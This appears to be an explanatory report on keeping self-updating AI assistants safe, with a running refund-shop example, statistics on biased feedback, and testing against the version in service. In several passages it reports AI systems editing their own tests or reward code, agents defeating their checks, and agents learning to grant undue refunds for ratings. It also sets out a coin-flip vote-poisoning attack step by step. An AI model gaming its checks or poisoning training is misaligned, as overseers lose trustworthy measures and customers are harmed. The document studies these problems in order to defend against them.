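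The public record that xAI had promised in May did not show the problem. xAI says its GitHub repository holds the prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot on X. But the programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the sentence about political correctness appeared nowhere in the repository's history. He said that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This is why the table requires the full text the model received as well as the prompt file. A review of edits to the file might not have caught the July change either, because the old instructions came in through other code.

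A few days later, xAI reported another fault (quoted in a second post by Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. xAI adjusted the prompts, but the meme had reached the model through a retrieval source that anybody can write to.

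The May and July incidents show that a few sentences of instructions can alter a public system's answers to unrelated questions within hours. People wrote those changes, so neither incident shows a feedback loop failing. But an update procedure with permission to edit the live prompt would have the same access that someone misused in May. An offensive answer doesn't prove that an instruction has changed. When X investigated Grok again in March 2026, OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) described the posts as responses to users' prompts.

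### Why a system that can edit its tests makes its scores uninformative

A test is useful because good candidates are more likely to pass it than bad ones. Suppose that half of the shop's candidates are good, and that its test passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A candidate that passes then has a 90% chance of being good:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that the update procedure can edit the test, and that for a share q of all candidates it makes an edit that guarantees a pass. The chance that a passing candidate is good becomes:

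P(good | pass) = [q + 0.95(1 − q)] / [q + 0.95(1 − q) + q + 0.10(1 − q)]

| Share of candidates with an edited test (q) | Candidates that pass | Passing candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 90% |
| 10% | 57% | 83% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the shop learns nothing from a pass, but its records would show the pass rate rising from 53% to 100%, which could look like progress.

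A search program that tries many changes and keeps the ones with higher scores will keep an edit that deletes three difficult test cases, because the score goes up just as it would after a real repair. This can happen without the system intending any deception. Developers of coding agents that rewrite their own code have seen such agents defeat the checks that were supposed to measure them.

Write access to the reward code causes the same problem during training. The easiest way to raise the reward may be to change the formula, which would be an extreme case of reward hacking, or raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Logs are just as sensitive, because if the shop calculates its error rate from logged refunds, an assistant that can leave a refund out of the log can lower that rate.

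Permissions matter for a slightly different reason, which is that they limit the damage a mistake can do. Suppose the shop tests its assistant with a refund limit of 20 dollars, and the assistant later raises the limit to 500. The test result is still correct for the version that was tested, but customers now use a version that could lose far more money per mistake.

People can also have an interest in an easy test. Abbas and colleagues observe that an operator benefits from loose limits on harm and low estimates of the damage failures do, since both make a system look more acceptable. They argue that the operator shouldn't set these figures alone and should at least publish them with its reasons. Regulators, independent overseers or the people who bear the risk could help set them, depending on the field.

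### What happened when agents updated themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents that improve themselves become less safe. It calls this harmful drift "misevolution" and looks for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

#### Weights

The researchers compared several models, each trained on tasks it had generated itself, with their starting versions. Every model scored lower on safety after the training. The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually.

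Another agent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks built around its own recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. Shao and colleagues found that safety could decline even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so checking that data for harmful examples would not have been enough.

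#### Memory

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The model's weights never changed. The agent worked through three rounds of real software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, first without the strategies and then with them.

With memory, the agent refused 54.4% of requests, down from 99.4%, and produced what the attacker wanted on 20.6%, up from 0.6%. On the remaining requests, about a quarter of the total, it neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

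A second experiment closely resembles the refund assistant. An agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service while storing its experiences, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

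The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses favoured whatever had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the record, none did. In one case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

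#### Tools

For tools, the team built 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second used that tool where security mattered, for instance on an archive designed to write files outside the intended folder.

In the paper's detailed results, agents created and reused vulnerable tools in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models. The introduction gives the figure as over 76%, but only GPT-4o reached 76.0%. On average, the tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning each new tool for flaws would have missed that second group, which is a reason to test the whole assistant after adding a tool.

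The agents were worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them.

#### Workflow

In the workflow experiment, a search program rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to raise its score on ordinary programming problems. The winning arrangement generated three solutions and chose one. The agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% before the search to 5.6% afterwards, even though the new arrangement looked harmless. When a request was malicious, the choosing step tended to pick the most detailed solution, which could also be the most complete malware. The new workflow would have passed a gate that measured only programming skill.

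#### Attempts to repair the damage

The researchers tried simple warnings in the agents' prompts. They told the memory agent to treat its stored experiences as references and make an independent decision, and they told the choosing step in the workflow to pay attention to safety. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original level:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After the update | With a warning |
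|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the 40 handwritten cases, the same kind of warning lowered the share of bad responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. Telling agents to assess outside code before accepting it worked better, raising the best refusal rate to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious samples were still not refused. Extra safety training after a model had finished training itself raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

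#### How far the results reach

These experiments are good evidence that several parts besides the weights belong on the inventory, but they are less useful for estimating how often a commercial system would fail. Some of the tests were small, with ten requests at each checkpoint in the customer-service experiment and 25 task pairs in the tool experiment. The researchers wrote the memories in the 40 cases themselves. In the tool experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested.

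The coding-memory experiment compared an agent with no stored strategies to one with strategies in its context, so we can't tell whether the lessons weakened its refusals or whether any long text about solving programming problems would have done so. Some of the self-trained models also started as base models, which hadn't had the usual safety training. Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings.

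Kongsilp's results with polite customers are consistent with this, but they concern task skill, so they don't confirm the loss of refusals. Shao and colleagues didn't put their updates through a safety gate either.

### When AI writes the code that trains and tests AI

Write access to critical components used to concern mainly human staff, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

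Anthropic gives one figure for the whole codebase, so it's unclear how much of this code trains, tests or monitors models. But a company that uses AI to write most of its code can no longer assume that a person wrote its tests. If it wants people to control those tests, it has to enforce this through permissions.

Human reviewers also have more code to check. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than quality. But if engineers spent as much time reading code as before, each line would still get only about an eighth of the attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the constraint.

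An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which makes it a useful but incomplete check. A reviewer may also share some blind spots with an author from the same model family. The same concern applies to the company's estimate that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, because another Claude model judged the results.

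How much faster AI makes the company's research is less certain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

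The permissions question doesn't depend on which estimate is right. Even if research has sped up only a little, a model that writes most of the code may be writing parts of the system that will evaluate its successor. A short list of critical files helps a company decide where to use its limited human attention. For example, the company might let Claude change a button's colour after an automated review but require an engineer to read any change to a safety test.

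### The case for letting a system change itself

The main argument for self-modification is that AI can do useful work that people wouldn't get round to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

AI can also search for improvements very quickly. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude could rewrite the training code, but Anthropic had fixed the goal and the measure in advance, and the result had to pass the same correctness checks. If Claude could have edited those checks, the 52-fold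 speedup would be very weak evidence of a real improvement.

Anthropic used a similar division of labour on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of Claude agents designed the experiments. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models, so even a high score on a well-protected test wasn't enough to tell whether the method was ready for use.

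Shao and colleagues don't oppose self-improving agents either, and they offer a checklist for deploying them. An agent's changes to itself should pass a safety test before going live. The operator should keep a permanent record of each change and a reliable way to undo it. New code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals or safety limits should trigger a human review.

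Abbas and colleagues would make some parts of the system easier to change than others. New facts and preferences can go into memory, where an operator can correct or delete them without retraining the model. One faster kind of learning also relies on memory, although shared entries still need testing. Only patterns that prove stable would go into the weights, after tests to check whether the model has lost any abilities.

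Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research and society can keep up. This would be an additional condition, and no single operator can meet it.

The strict limits on critical components have a drawback. Tests go out of date, and the system cannot correct them itself, even though it handles thousands of conversations and may be the first to encounter the problem. Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, but a test case still treats a refund on day 45 as an error. The update procedure would keep rejecting candidates that followed the new policy. The assistant should be able to report the conflict and even suggest a correction, but the test team should decide whether to accept it. The team can then run both the candidate and the version in service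 on the corrected test, so that the change in marking doesn't skew the comparison.

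## Collecting feedback as evidence

When the refund assistant reports that a test case contradicts the new policy, that report is feedback. The shop needs to store it until a person has checked it, and can keep ratings, complaints and corrections from staff in the same place.

### A store that can't change the assistant

The feedback store has no write access to the production model. A new record can at most prompt a person or program to build a candidate model.

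Like the shop's other logs, the store is append-only and takes entries only from the logging service. Staff can't remove a complaint that makes them look bad, and corrections are added as new entries that point to the old ones. If a reviewer decides that a conversation rated five stars included a refund that wasn't due, the customer's rating stays unchanged and the reviewer's finding is added beside it under their name. Another reviewer can later add a different finding without erasing the first.

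Each record would hold:

- the conversation, with every tool call and its result
- the feedback as it arrived, and whether it concerns one answer or the whole conversation
- the exact model, prompt, tools, settings and documents behind the answer
- a code that stands for the customer, the age of the account and the channel the feedback came through
- what the customer agreed to, and the date by which the shop must delete the record

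The second item is easy to overlook. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, for example, covered entire Claude conversations, not single replies.

Before anyone reads the records, the store divides the customers into three groups, which it can do by turning each customer's code and a secret key into a number from 0 to 99. Customers with numbers up to 79 go into the training group, 80 to 89 into the tuning group, and 90 to 99 into a sequestered test group that only the test team can open. While building a candidate, the team uses the tuning group to choose between prompts and settings, and can look at the scores on that group as often as it likes.

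The feedback store splits conversations into training and test sets by customer because one person may write five times about the same missing parcel. Splitting by conversation would put near-copies of that complaint in both sets, and a candidate model could score well by memorising it. The split happens before anyone reads the conversations because readers may unintentionally put the easy ones in the test set.

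This doesn't remove every overlap. Some people have two accounts, and a delivery strike will produce the same complaint in all three groups. The test team still has to remove near-duplicates and add conversations from after the training period.

### Consent, retention and deletion

A customer who asks about a parcel has not necessarily agreed to let the shop train a model on the conversation. The shop should record each permission separately, along with the wording the customer saw. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which describes a public research chatbot, reports its statistics only for users who had agreed to the public release of their data.

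Retention rules also affect what the operator can learn later. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to compare late 2024 with late 2025. They warn that their sample of more than 500,000 conversations may over-represent problems. After a year, a shop with a similar rule would have kept only the conversations of people who leave ratings. It could avoid this by keeping a small random sample for just as long, if customers agree.

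Deleting customer data conflicts with an append-only store. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with its own key and destroy the key on request, leaving only an entry showing that a record existed. But a model already trained on the text keeps whatever it learned. The team needs a list of the records used to train each candidate model so it can exclude deleted ones from the next. If a deleted record was a test case, the test has changed too, and the team should rescore both model versions on the remaining cases.

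### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the customer liked the result | Within minutes | Few people leave one, and an undue refund pleases them |
| Edit kept | How much of a draft a member of staff used | Within minutes | Busy staff may send a wrong draft unchanged |
| Repeated request | Whether the customer thinks the problem remains | Minutes to days | Some people ask again hoping for a better offer, and others give up |
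| Complaint | A problem that seemed worth reporting | Hours to weeks | Nobody complains about an error in their favour |
| Expert review | Whether the assistant followed the rules | Days | It is expensive, and reviewers make mistakes |
| Later outcome | What happened, such as a parcel turning up | Days to months | It may have other causes, and the version may have changed by then |

Ratings can be very scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They rated 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating, compared with 19% on the public research chatbot. Self-reports suggest higher rates still. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who said how often they rated answers, 23.0% said most times they used it and another 5.8% said every time.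 These figures come from different products and different people, so the shop should measure its own rate.

Nam and colleagues looked for a more common signal in the tone of the developer's next message. A language model detected a positive or negative tone, mostly negative, in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as often as developers left ratings. Two researchers then labelled a sample by hand. Their labels matched the model's for 85% of the messages it had classified as negative and 69% of those it had classified as positive. The model had at first misread pasted error messages as anger, so the team separated out the developer's own words and classified those again.

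Tone measures the developer's opinion of an answer, and a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Acceptance rate, a familiar alternative, works for autocompletion, but a chat answer often contains nothing to accept. Return rate, another familiar measure, is slow to collect and doesn't show the operator what went wrong. Developers with a more negative tone were somewhat less likely to return in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15.

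Users can reverse an early verdict if they learn what happened. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering Claude conversations got good ratings overall, but ratings were well below average where users had already acted on Claude's words, often with signs of regret. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Kongsilp's simulated customers likewise thanked the agent for failures they couldn't see. To catch errors like these, the shop needs a reviewer with access to the order records.

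### Why a 10% failure rate can look like 31%

Suppose 100,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 monthly conversations fail, and every failure leaves a dissatisfied customer. Of the dissatisfied customers, 2% leave a rating, compared with only 0.5% of the satisfied ones. All the ratings are honest.

- Negative ratings: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000
- Positive ratings: 900,000 × 0.005 = 4,500
- Apparent failure rate: 2,000 / 6,500 ≈ 31%

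Collecting more ratings won't correct the estimate. With 6,500 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 29.6% to 31.9%, so the shop would be quite sure of a figure three times the true one.

To recover the true rate, the shop would need to know how much more readily dissatisfied customers leave ratings. If a is the apparent failure rate and k is that ratio, the true rate f is:

f = a / [a + k(1 − a)]

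Here k is 4, which gives 10%. But the same 6,500 ratings would fit other values of k just as well:

| Dissatisfied customers are this many times likelier to rate (k) | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 4% |

Comparing two months is risky for the same reason. If the shop moves its rating button and half as many satisfied customers notice it, positive ratings fall to 2,250 and the apparent failure rate rises to 47%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

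#### Auditing a random sample

A random audit avoids the problem because the shop, not the customer, selects which conversations are assessed. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen conversations against the order records and find 100 failures. The estimated failure rate is 10%, with an interval of about 8.1% to 11.9%. This interval is wider than the one from the ratings, but it is centred on the right number.

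The audit also makes the ratings more useful. If about 100,000 conversations failed and 2,000 customers left a negative rating, about 2% of dissatisfied customers leave ratings. The same calculation for satisfied customers gives 0.5%, so k, the ratio of the two rates, is about 4. The shop can then watch the ratings for sudden changes between audits, keeping in mind that k can change too.

The failure rate also has to be corrected for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of failures, wrongly fail 2% of good conversations, and report 108 failures in a sample of 1,000. The true failure rate is then about (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 10%. To estimate the reviewers' two rates, the shop needs a second, more careful review of some of the conversations.

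Rare faults are easier to find in a sample drawn only from the conversations where they can occur. Suppose a service handles one million conversations a month, and one in 1,000 ends in an undue refund. A random audit of 1,000 conversations will find about one. If 50,000 of the month's conversations end in a refund of any kind, reviewing 500 of those at random should find about ten. Each reviewed conversation represents 100 refund conversations, so ten undue refunds in the sample give a monthly estimate of 1,000.

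#### Can statistics replace the audit?

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate the true share of good answers from user ratings without labelling conversations. They took 10,232 answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated 62% of them as good, and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. The plain average of the ratings put the share of good answers at 26%. Weighting each topic by its traffic raised the estimate only to 38%, because unhappy users were still over-represented within each topic.

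Ratings alone can't fix that. For each topic, the operator sees only how many people rated and how many ratings were positive, which isn't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of good answers, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. The researchers therefore added assumptions about the response rates, and the estimate rose to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true figure in all 50 repeats of the simulation.

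The assumptions matched the simulation suspiciously well, though. The model's assumed response rate for satisfied users was about 7%, exactly the middle of the range used in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, the assumptions made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

The refund shop couldn't get the necessary facts from its feedback channel, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that any operator can. Its dashboard would show 0.44 negative ratings for every positive one, but the model requires k, which is 4, and the shop can't calculate k from that ratio without knowing the failure rate. The method also dropped almost half of the original 20,000 answers because they fitted no clear topic, and an assistant may fail most on unusual requests. The method might help to spread an audit's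 findings across topics, but only once the audit has been done.

### Poisoning through feedback

So far the customers have been honest. In a poisoning attack, somebody gives false feedback to change what a model learns.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the example people usually cite, shows that hostile users can steer a public bot within hours, but it isn't good evidence that they can poison a model's training. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, said it would get smarter as people talked to it, and took it offline within a day after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which involves no learning. Microsoft has never published enough detail to establish whether the rest came from retraining, stored phrases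 or the conversation Tay was having at the time.

#### Teaching a model about an animal that doesn't exist

*LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues, tests that directly. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the replies, but can't write the replies that go into the training data. The attacker gets around this by asking the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples if it lands heads, or that no such species is known if it lands tails. The attacker then votes for the false answer when it appears and against the true one.

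The coin matters because the model would learn very little from a vote for an answer it was certain to give. GPT-5 produced the false answer in 43% of tries, so the trick also gets the desired text out of a strong model. The researchers trained open models with about 7 billion parameters, not GPT-5, and the main results come from one of those open models, Zephyr.

Of the 2,000 training records, 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of two-way multiple-choice trials. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a gate that relied on that test would have approved the poisoned candidate.

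The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 records, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge of wags and financial news. Even with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. In code, however, with the original 10% of poisoned records, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact.

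The paper also reports trying a training method that learns from pairs of answers. It calls the result comparable, but its figure for multiple choice was only 11%.

#### How many votes an attacker needs

In the financial-news test, the number of poisoned records mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for training on human feedback, where attackers had to poison at least 5% of the data to succeed. It does not explain why this training resists poisoning as well as it does.

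The figures may differ because the attacks had different goals, and because a choice between two headlines is easy to corrupt. The difference matters little in practice for the refund shop, which collects 6,500 ratings a month. About 100 false votes would make up 1.5% of the total, and about 340 would make up 5%. One patient person with a few dozen accounts could cast either number.

It is unknown whether this would work on a commercial assistant. The researchers assumed that votes go into training without any filter for this kind of abuse, and they couldn't test companies' private safeguards. However, user votes can enter a commercial model's training, since OpenAI used thumbs-up data to train GPT-4o.

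#### Defences

Rate limits are the simplest defence. If the shop counts at most five votes per account each month, an attacker needs 20 accounts to get 100 votes counted in a month, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Provenance, the record of where feedback came from, helps more. The shop can count only votes from customers with a real order, and set aside any conversation in which the customer dictated the answer. But an attacker can buy something cheap to get a vote, and a real customer can lie.

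Outlier checks are meant to catch odd patterns, such as 50 new accounts praising the same sentence. They work best against careless attackers. Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their coin-flip prompt, which made the attack slightly more effective in open-ended tests. A filter for one phrase would miss much of an attack like this.

Quarantine means holding new feedback for a while before anyone trains on it. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use a version of this for a guardrail, a component that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. The system logs users' reports of wrong decisions while it runs, but turns them into rules only in a separate offline step. It then ignores a general rule until enough evidence supports it. With s reports for a rule and c against, its confidence in the rule is a low quantile of this distribution:

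Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

If confidence is set at the 5% quantile, for example, a rule with one supporting report and none against gets a confidence of 0.22. Ten supporting reports raise it to 0.76, and 50 raise it to 0.94. A rule that has been right once therefore counts for much less than one that has been right 50 times, even though both have a perfect record.

Kim and colleagues report that the system held up in simulations even when 20% of the labels were wrong, which is good protection against honest mistakes. But 50 reports from one person's accounts also produce a confidence of 0.94, because the formula treats them as independent. Holding feedback back only helps if somebody can recognise the attack during the delay.

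The strongest protection is to stop votes from deciding what the model learns. The shop can use them to choose which conversations reviewers look at, and train only on what the reviewers confirm. False votes would then waste the reviewers' time but couldn't teach the assistant anything by themselves. This would make the training set much smaller. The sequestered test needs the same rule, because about a tenth of an attacker's accounts will land in the test group. If votes decided which answers were correct there, a poisoned candidate would score higher for agreeing with the attacker.

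### What a complaint can become

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant refused her a refund for a parcel that never came. A reviewer finds that the lookup tool returned an older order, which had arrived, and that the assistant did not account for the date. The complaint can now serve three purposes.

Once a reported problem is diagnosed as a fault, it goes to the engineers who maintain the lookup tool. They need the original log, the versions affected, an estimate of how many other customers had the same problem, and the name of whoever has to fix it.

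A test case built from a refund conversation needs the customer's messages, a copy of the order data with the personal details replaced, and the required result, a refund for the right order in the order system. It should leave out the assistant's old reply, since a good candidate may word its reply differently. It also needs the date of the refund policy it relies on, so the test team can find the case when the policy changes.

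A training example can follow Meituan's format, which cuts off the conversation at the first wrong step and adds a verified repair. Here the assistant should have noticed the old date and looked again. If the tool alone had been at fault, there would be no training example. The repair should also be narrow. Li and colleagues avoid training on fully rewritten answers because a rewrite can change the organisation, detail and style, and the model would learn those changes along with the correction.

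Some complaints don't contain enough information for a training example. A bare thumbs-down shows that something went wrong but not what the assistant should have done. In Tablan and colleagues' memory system, an agent that learns only that it failed may record what to avoid but may not claim to know the right action.

The shop should keep these as separate records, because one complaint can't be both a training example and a fair test. Which one it may become depends on the customer's group. But engineers can't repair a fault in the lookup tool without reading the complaint, even if the customer belongs to the sequestered group. Once they have read it, the test team should move it to an open set of known problems and replace it with a new conversation. Every later candidate must also pass the open set.

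The records also expire at different times. The engineers can close the fault report when the tool works again, but the test case stays useful until the policy changes. If the customer withdraws her permission for training, the training example must be deleted immediately, even if the other two records are kept.

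## Testing a candidate against the version in service

The shop can build a set of test conversations from complaints and audits and run them through both the candidate and the version in service. Comparing the two overall scores isn't enough, because a candidate can score higher and still fail thousands of conversations that the old version handled correctly.

### A better average can hide new mistakes

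Suppose the version in service gets 90% of conversations right and the candidate gets 92%. Comparing them case by case gives this table:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version in service right | 86% | 4% |
| Version in service wrong | 6% | 4% |

Across 1,000,000 conversations, the candidate corrects 60,000 answers that the old version got wrong, but gets 40,000 wrong that the old version got right. Those 40,000 are called negative flips.

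The two averages aren't enough to calculate how many conversations the candidate gets wrong that the current version gets right. The score would rise from 90% to 92% if the candidate fixed 2% of conversations and broke none, but also if it fixed 10% and broke 8%. The shop could therefore have anywhere from 0 to 80,000 newly wrong conversations.

It also matters which customers get the new mistakes. If one region accounts for 50,000 conversations and half of the negative flips occur there, 40% of that region's customers get a wrong answer they wouldn't have got before.

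### Negative flips from 2020 to 2026

The term comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

For the refund assistant, this is 4%. Some later papers divide by the number of cases the old model got right instead, which gives 4.4%, so published rates aren't always comparable.

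Yan and colleagues at Amazon trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Both copies scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing the average score.

The paper's main remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. In one experiment it cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

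Later research found the same problem in other settings. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) covers updates that leave a model open to attack on particular inputs where the old model was resistant. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes an adapter trained to keep a language model compatible with its predecessor when the underlying model changes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips in classification are most likely when a model has to learn new categories. If the shop teaches its assistant to handle damaged parcels, it should therefore retest how the assistant handles missing ones.

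Flips can also occur when the main model stays the same. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an old keyword search with newer search models. With ten passages per question, one replacement found relevant text for 2,959 of 3,452 questions, up from 1,600, but it failed on 63 where the old search had succeeded. When the search could return only one passage, the replacements failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions where the old search had succeeded, depending on the model and the document collection. Mixing old and new results reduced these losses, but sometimes also reduced the gain.

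A model taught to decline questions may also start declining ones it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore limits how many correct answers the model may lose. The shop could set a similar limit when it teaches its assistant to hand more cases to staff.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found that no single signal was the best predictor, across all tasks, of which problems a new version would fail after the old one had solved them. Predicting these failures would take less work than testing for them. The study compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a set of programming problems, each older model had solved 43 to 125 of the problems that could be compared, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. The new model's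 confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities helped more often.

### A test plan for the refund assistant

The team writes its test plan before it sees any results. This example is for a candidate that should handle missing parcels better:

| What the team tests | Cases | Pass rule |
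|---|---|---|
| Intended gain | Complaints about missing parcels | The whole 95% interval for the change lies above zero |
| Regressions by customer group and task | Every region, language and type of request | 95% confidence that no group loses more than 2 points |
| Negative flips | Every case that only the old version gets right | A reviewer reads each one, and none involves a wrong payment |
| Safety | Undue refunds, planted instructions, requests for other customers' data | No failures in 3,000 trials of each kind |
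| Past incidents | The open set of known problems | Every case passes five times out of five |

The 2 points in the second row are the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the rule allows. A manager has to choose it, because statistics can't determine how much harm to one group is acceptable.

To replay an incident, the team must recreate the circumstances as well as the customer's message. The simulated database has to contain the old order that the lookup tool mishandled. The team runs each incident five times because the assistant's answers vary. A candidate that still fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five runs.

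The tests should also check the actions the assistant takes before its final message. Qi and colleagues warn that a small error early in an agent's actions can have serious consequences later. If an assistant refunds the right customer without looking up the delivery, the refund is correct only by luck, but a test of the outcome alone would pass it.

Writing the pass rule before testing prevents the team from choosing whichever measure, group or candidate happens to look good. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated searches through 100 harmful candidates. Each candidate had about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, but at least one passed in 97.5% of searches. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The team can also pick one candidate using development data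 and then test it once on fresh cases. If it fails, the old version stays in service, and a repaired candidate needs new test data.

### What zero failures can establish

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show with that confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

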